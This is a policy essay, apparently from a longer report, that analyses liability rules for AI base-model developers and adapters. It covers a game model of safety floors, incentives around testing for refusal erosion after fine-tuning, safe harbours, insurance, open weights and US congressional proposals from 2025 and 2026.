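| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Base model must reach 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Base model 0.30, product 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
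| Base model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, only the specialist has to meet a floor, which is set slightly below the safety level the market was already providing. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 whatever base model it receives, so it saves its money. The specialist makes up the difference because a small profit is better than none, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A stricter floor of 0.60 makes the product safer, but the specialist does nearly all the safety work and earns nothing.

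Setting floors for both companies raises both safety and profits. The companies could not get the same result by promising each other to invest 0.30, because a promise, unlike a binding floor, would leave the specialist free to invest less. Once the generalist had invested 0.30, the specialist could earn 0.2125 by investing only 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it kept its promise. The generalist would then earn 0.185, less than if it had never agreed.

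Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, there is a weak floor on the specialist that backfires. The range of harmful floors widens as the generalist's share grows. They also find the effect in the version with performance, as long as both companies would invest in safety and performance without any rule.

The game is about minimum standards, not damages. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Damages are harder to predict, because a company knows what a minimum standard requires but can only guess what a court will award and whether the claimant can prove the case. Negligence is the form of liability closest to a minimum standard, because a company that takes reasonable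 care owes nothing.

The game also assumes that the specialist keeps all the safety it receives, which is in doubt for refusals. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can degrade earlier investments in safety, especially in open-weight models. This could greatly reduce the generalist's incentive to invest. If only half of the generalist's contribution survived, it would invest 0.125 instead of 0.25, and just 0.0625 would reach the product. Final safety would fall from 0.50 to about 0.31.

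In the game, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, as if customers could see that safety and would pay for it. But durability doesn't show in an adapter's first tests, so a developer that made its model more robust would have trouble charging for the improvement, or even attracting more downloads, unless it could prove the model was better.

### Why a developer might prefer not to test

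Proving that a base model is robust requires testing it, and the result may be bad. A developer that finds refusal erosion and releases the model anyway has created evidence for a future claimant, while one that never tested for it can say it didn't know about the problem.

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially troubling because society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

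Ignorance is often no defence, because courts also consider what a developer could have known. A developer releasing a model today can hardly call refusal erosion unforeseeable. But the claimant must still persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have tested for it, which is much harder than producing an employee's memo reporting the problem.

The decision can be written as a small calculation. Suppose that a trial costs *T*, that there is a probability *q* that the model is weak, and that repairing a weak model before release costs *F*. Let *L* be the damages the developer expects to pay if it releases a weak model without testing it. If the developer would repair any weakness it found, testing is cheaper than ignorance when

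*L* > *F* + *T*/*q*

If a trial costs $20,000, the chance of weakness is one in four and a repair costs $1 million, *L* must exceed $1.08 million for the developer to run the trial. Almost all of that is the cost of the repair, so subsidizing the trial would barely change the decision. Heavier damages for concealing a known weakness would not change it either, because this developer would never conceal one. Raising *L* would help, for example by treating the failure to run a standard trial as careless in itself.

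Deliberate ignorance is less useful to the developer of an open model than to the developer of a closed one, because anyone can run the trial on the released weights. Once someone publishes a bad result, the developer can no longer claim ignorance. Outsiders still can't find a warning that an employee gave before release, so the developer keeps some advantage from not asking questions.

Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a claimant's case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model does something very similar to a deliberate wrong or a crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. This would make internal evidence less important. Courts already do something similar for products that malfunction. An assistant that gives out a dangerous dosing schedule might qualify. The proposal would help claimants less against the base developer, because the malfunction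 occurred in a product that another company had tuned and updated.

### Choosing a rule

A liability rule can fail even if developers test, because a developer that pays only part of the damages has less reason to prevent them. Suppose that robust pretraining would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of injuries across all the products built on one model. A developer that expects to pay 20 per cent of the damages, as in the million-dollar example, would save only $2 million, so it would not invest. It would invest only if it expected to pay more than 30 per cent.

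The more-likely-than-not standard can distort the incentive further. If claimants had only average figures, a developer whose final window caused a quarter of the injuries would owe no damages, so it would save nothing in damages by choosing a better window. A developer whose window caused 64 per cent could have to pay for all the injuries, including those its window did not cause.

Under *strict liability*, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but American claims about design and warnings still require a foreseeable risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a hearing in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Unless the new rule explicitly excluded ignorance as an excuse, it would change little about liability for a deliberate choice of final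 window.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability takes too little account of benefits that go to other people. The objection is strong when the model is free. Thousands of adapters may profit from such a model, and if its developer receives none of those profits but has to pay for every injury, it might release too little. Under negligence, a court can consider the benefits to others when it decides whether the developer acted reasonably.

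Negligence would work best if companies knew what reasonable care required. A base developer might have to run the standard erosion trial, and an adapter might have to run refusal tests and replay safety examples during tuning. This would set a minimum for both companies, which in the game gave better results than a minimum for the specialist alone. Without such a standard, developers could wait years for enough judgments to learn what courts expect.

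A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets stated conditions, could provide the certainty sooner. Here the conditions would be testing and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar exchange in her RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect developers who publish model cards and design specifications from some claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. It would not protect the developer of a health assistant sold directly to the public.

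A safe harbour would give developers a reason to test for refusal erosion, because they would be protected only if they tested and published the results, even if they are poor. Adapters could then compare models, and a developer with a poor result would lose some users to competitors, which would give it a reason to improve the model. This depends on adapters caring about the results, so they would have to remain liable for unsafe updates.

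The conditions would have to be set carefully, because a developer that could qualify by filling in a form might do nothing more, just as the generalist in the game stopped investing when a weak rule made the specialist responsible. Full immunity would also leave the injured user with nothing if the adapter was insolvent. A more cautious version would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it ran and published the standard trial, but would let the claimant rebut this. It would not protect a developer that hid a second, worse result or contaminated its training data by mistake.

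*Insurance* could make durability financially valuable before anyone gets hurt. An insurer that covered adapters could charge less for products built on a model with a good erosion figure, or require a refusal test after every update. Compulsory cover would also help users whose adapter went bankrupt. But insurers rely on claims being more or less independent, and a weakness in a popular base model could affect thousands of products at once. Insurers also have little claims history for calculating premiums. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some businesses' ordinary policies may not cover this kind of claim.

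The remaining option is *no upstream liability*, under which only the adapter is liable to the user. This rule is simple, and the chemistry experiment supports it, since a few thousand safety examples restored refusals on every base model. An adapter that bore the whole loss would have good reason to use such examples. It would also have reason to choose a durable base model, but it couldn't recognize one if developers published nothing. A developer that had measured a serious weakness and hidden it would pay nothing. Even someone who wants to protect open releases could accept an exception for that developer, because a company can avoid this kind of liability by disclosing the weaknesses it finds.

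### Whether free releases would survive

The strongest worry about upstream liability is that it would make developers stop giving models away. A developer that releases weights for free can't raise its price to cover expected damages or withdraw a faulty version, as one that sells access can. The game gives this worry some support. If the generalist has to meet a floor of 0.30 but receives less than about 12 per cent of the revenue, it loses money and withdraws, leaving the specialist with no model to adapt.

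However, few large developers release models without expecting to gain from them. Some want to sell cloud services or processors, while others want to recruit researchers or set a technical standard. Those gains count as a share of the revenue and may be enough to pay for an erosion trial. The worry is more serious for universities and small laboratories, which is another reason to excuse research models from the trial.

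A developer might reasonably refuse to release a model if it had to pay for everything that strangers did with it. It has less reason to refuse if it can avoid liability by running a test and reporting the result honestly. A rule about refusal erosion would still allow models whose refusals erode easily, which may be good enough for an adapter building a tool to sort invoices.

A related argument is that liability would help foreign competitors. At the September hearing, Republican senators stressed the need to keep up with China. Chinese developers could avoid paying damages because American courts can't easily reach them. Liability would therefore make American models more expensive to provide, and adapters might switch to Chinese ones.

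Adapters would have a reason not to switch, though, because they could not recover any of the loss from a developer that no court could reach. In the million-dollar example, choosing the foreign model would cost an adapter the $200,000 that it could otherwise recover under joint and several liability. The argument fails for small adapters that would go bankrupt in either case, who may be the ones most attracted to free models. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to consider the unrecoverable $200,000 when setting the premium.

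Open weights also have benefits that a liability rule should preserve. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubted that open models would have this effect. The companies have a point about refusal erosion, because outsiders can test an open model in ways they can't test a closed one.

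### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would affect these incentives, but none had become law by early October 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

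This duty is more like the floors in the game than a right to damages. An official could demand evidence before anyone got hurt, which would answer part of Ramakrishnan's concern about developers that don't investigate. But the talks concerned large companies and catastrophic risks, so the law might never apply to an ordinary open base model that loses refusals. The definition of a state AI law would matter most to the injured user. If it included negligence and product liability claims about AI, the user could lose the main way of getting compensation without gaining another.

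The White House has also pressed for uniform national rules. In December 2025 it issued an executive order that sought to override state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 it released a legislative framework urging Congress to set a national standard (Hoover Institution, 2026). A further order in June created a voluntary scheme for developers to share advanced models with federal evaluators. In late September, executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reported. These commitments would not by themselves give an injured user a legal claim.

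Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower bill by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It concerns hacking by *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on their own. As Graham describes it, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Because of the words "should have known", a developer would gain less protection from liability by not testing. The bill would not help someone hurt by a dosing schedule, since that harm doesn't involve hacking.

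On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as draft legislation to help people harmed by AI systems seek damages.

The AI LEAD Act, an older proposal that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced on 29 September 2025, is the closest to the running example. Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question that divides American courts. Under the bill, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants could sue developers over defective designs,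 missing warnings and broken express promises. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

The Act would also make those who deploy an AI system liable in some circumstances, including when they substantially modify it. That could cover the adapter, and perhaps the gyms, but a court would have to decide whether a base model is itself an AI system and whether its developer remains liable after the modification. The section headings on Congress.wiki include "unconscionable liability limitations" and a registration requirement for foreign providers. The first could affect licences that disclaim responsibility. If registration gave claimants someone in the United States to serve, foreign developers would lose part of their advantage, though claimants might still struggle to collect damages.

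The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that two Senate AI bills would make developers and deployers spend more time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" before release. For a base model, much of that extra work could be a single standard test. The complaint is stronger if the law is unclear about what else a court might expect, because developers would then spend money on lawyers and paperwork that do nothing to make refusals last.
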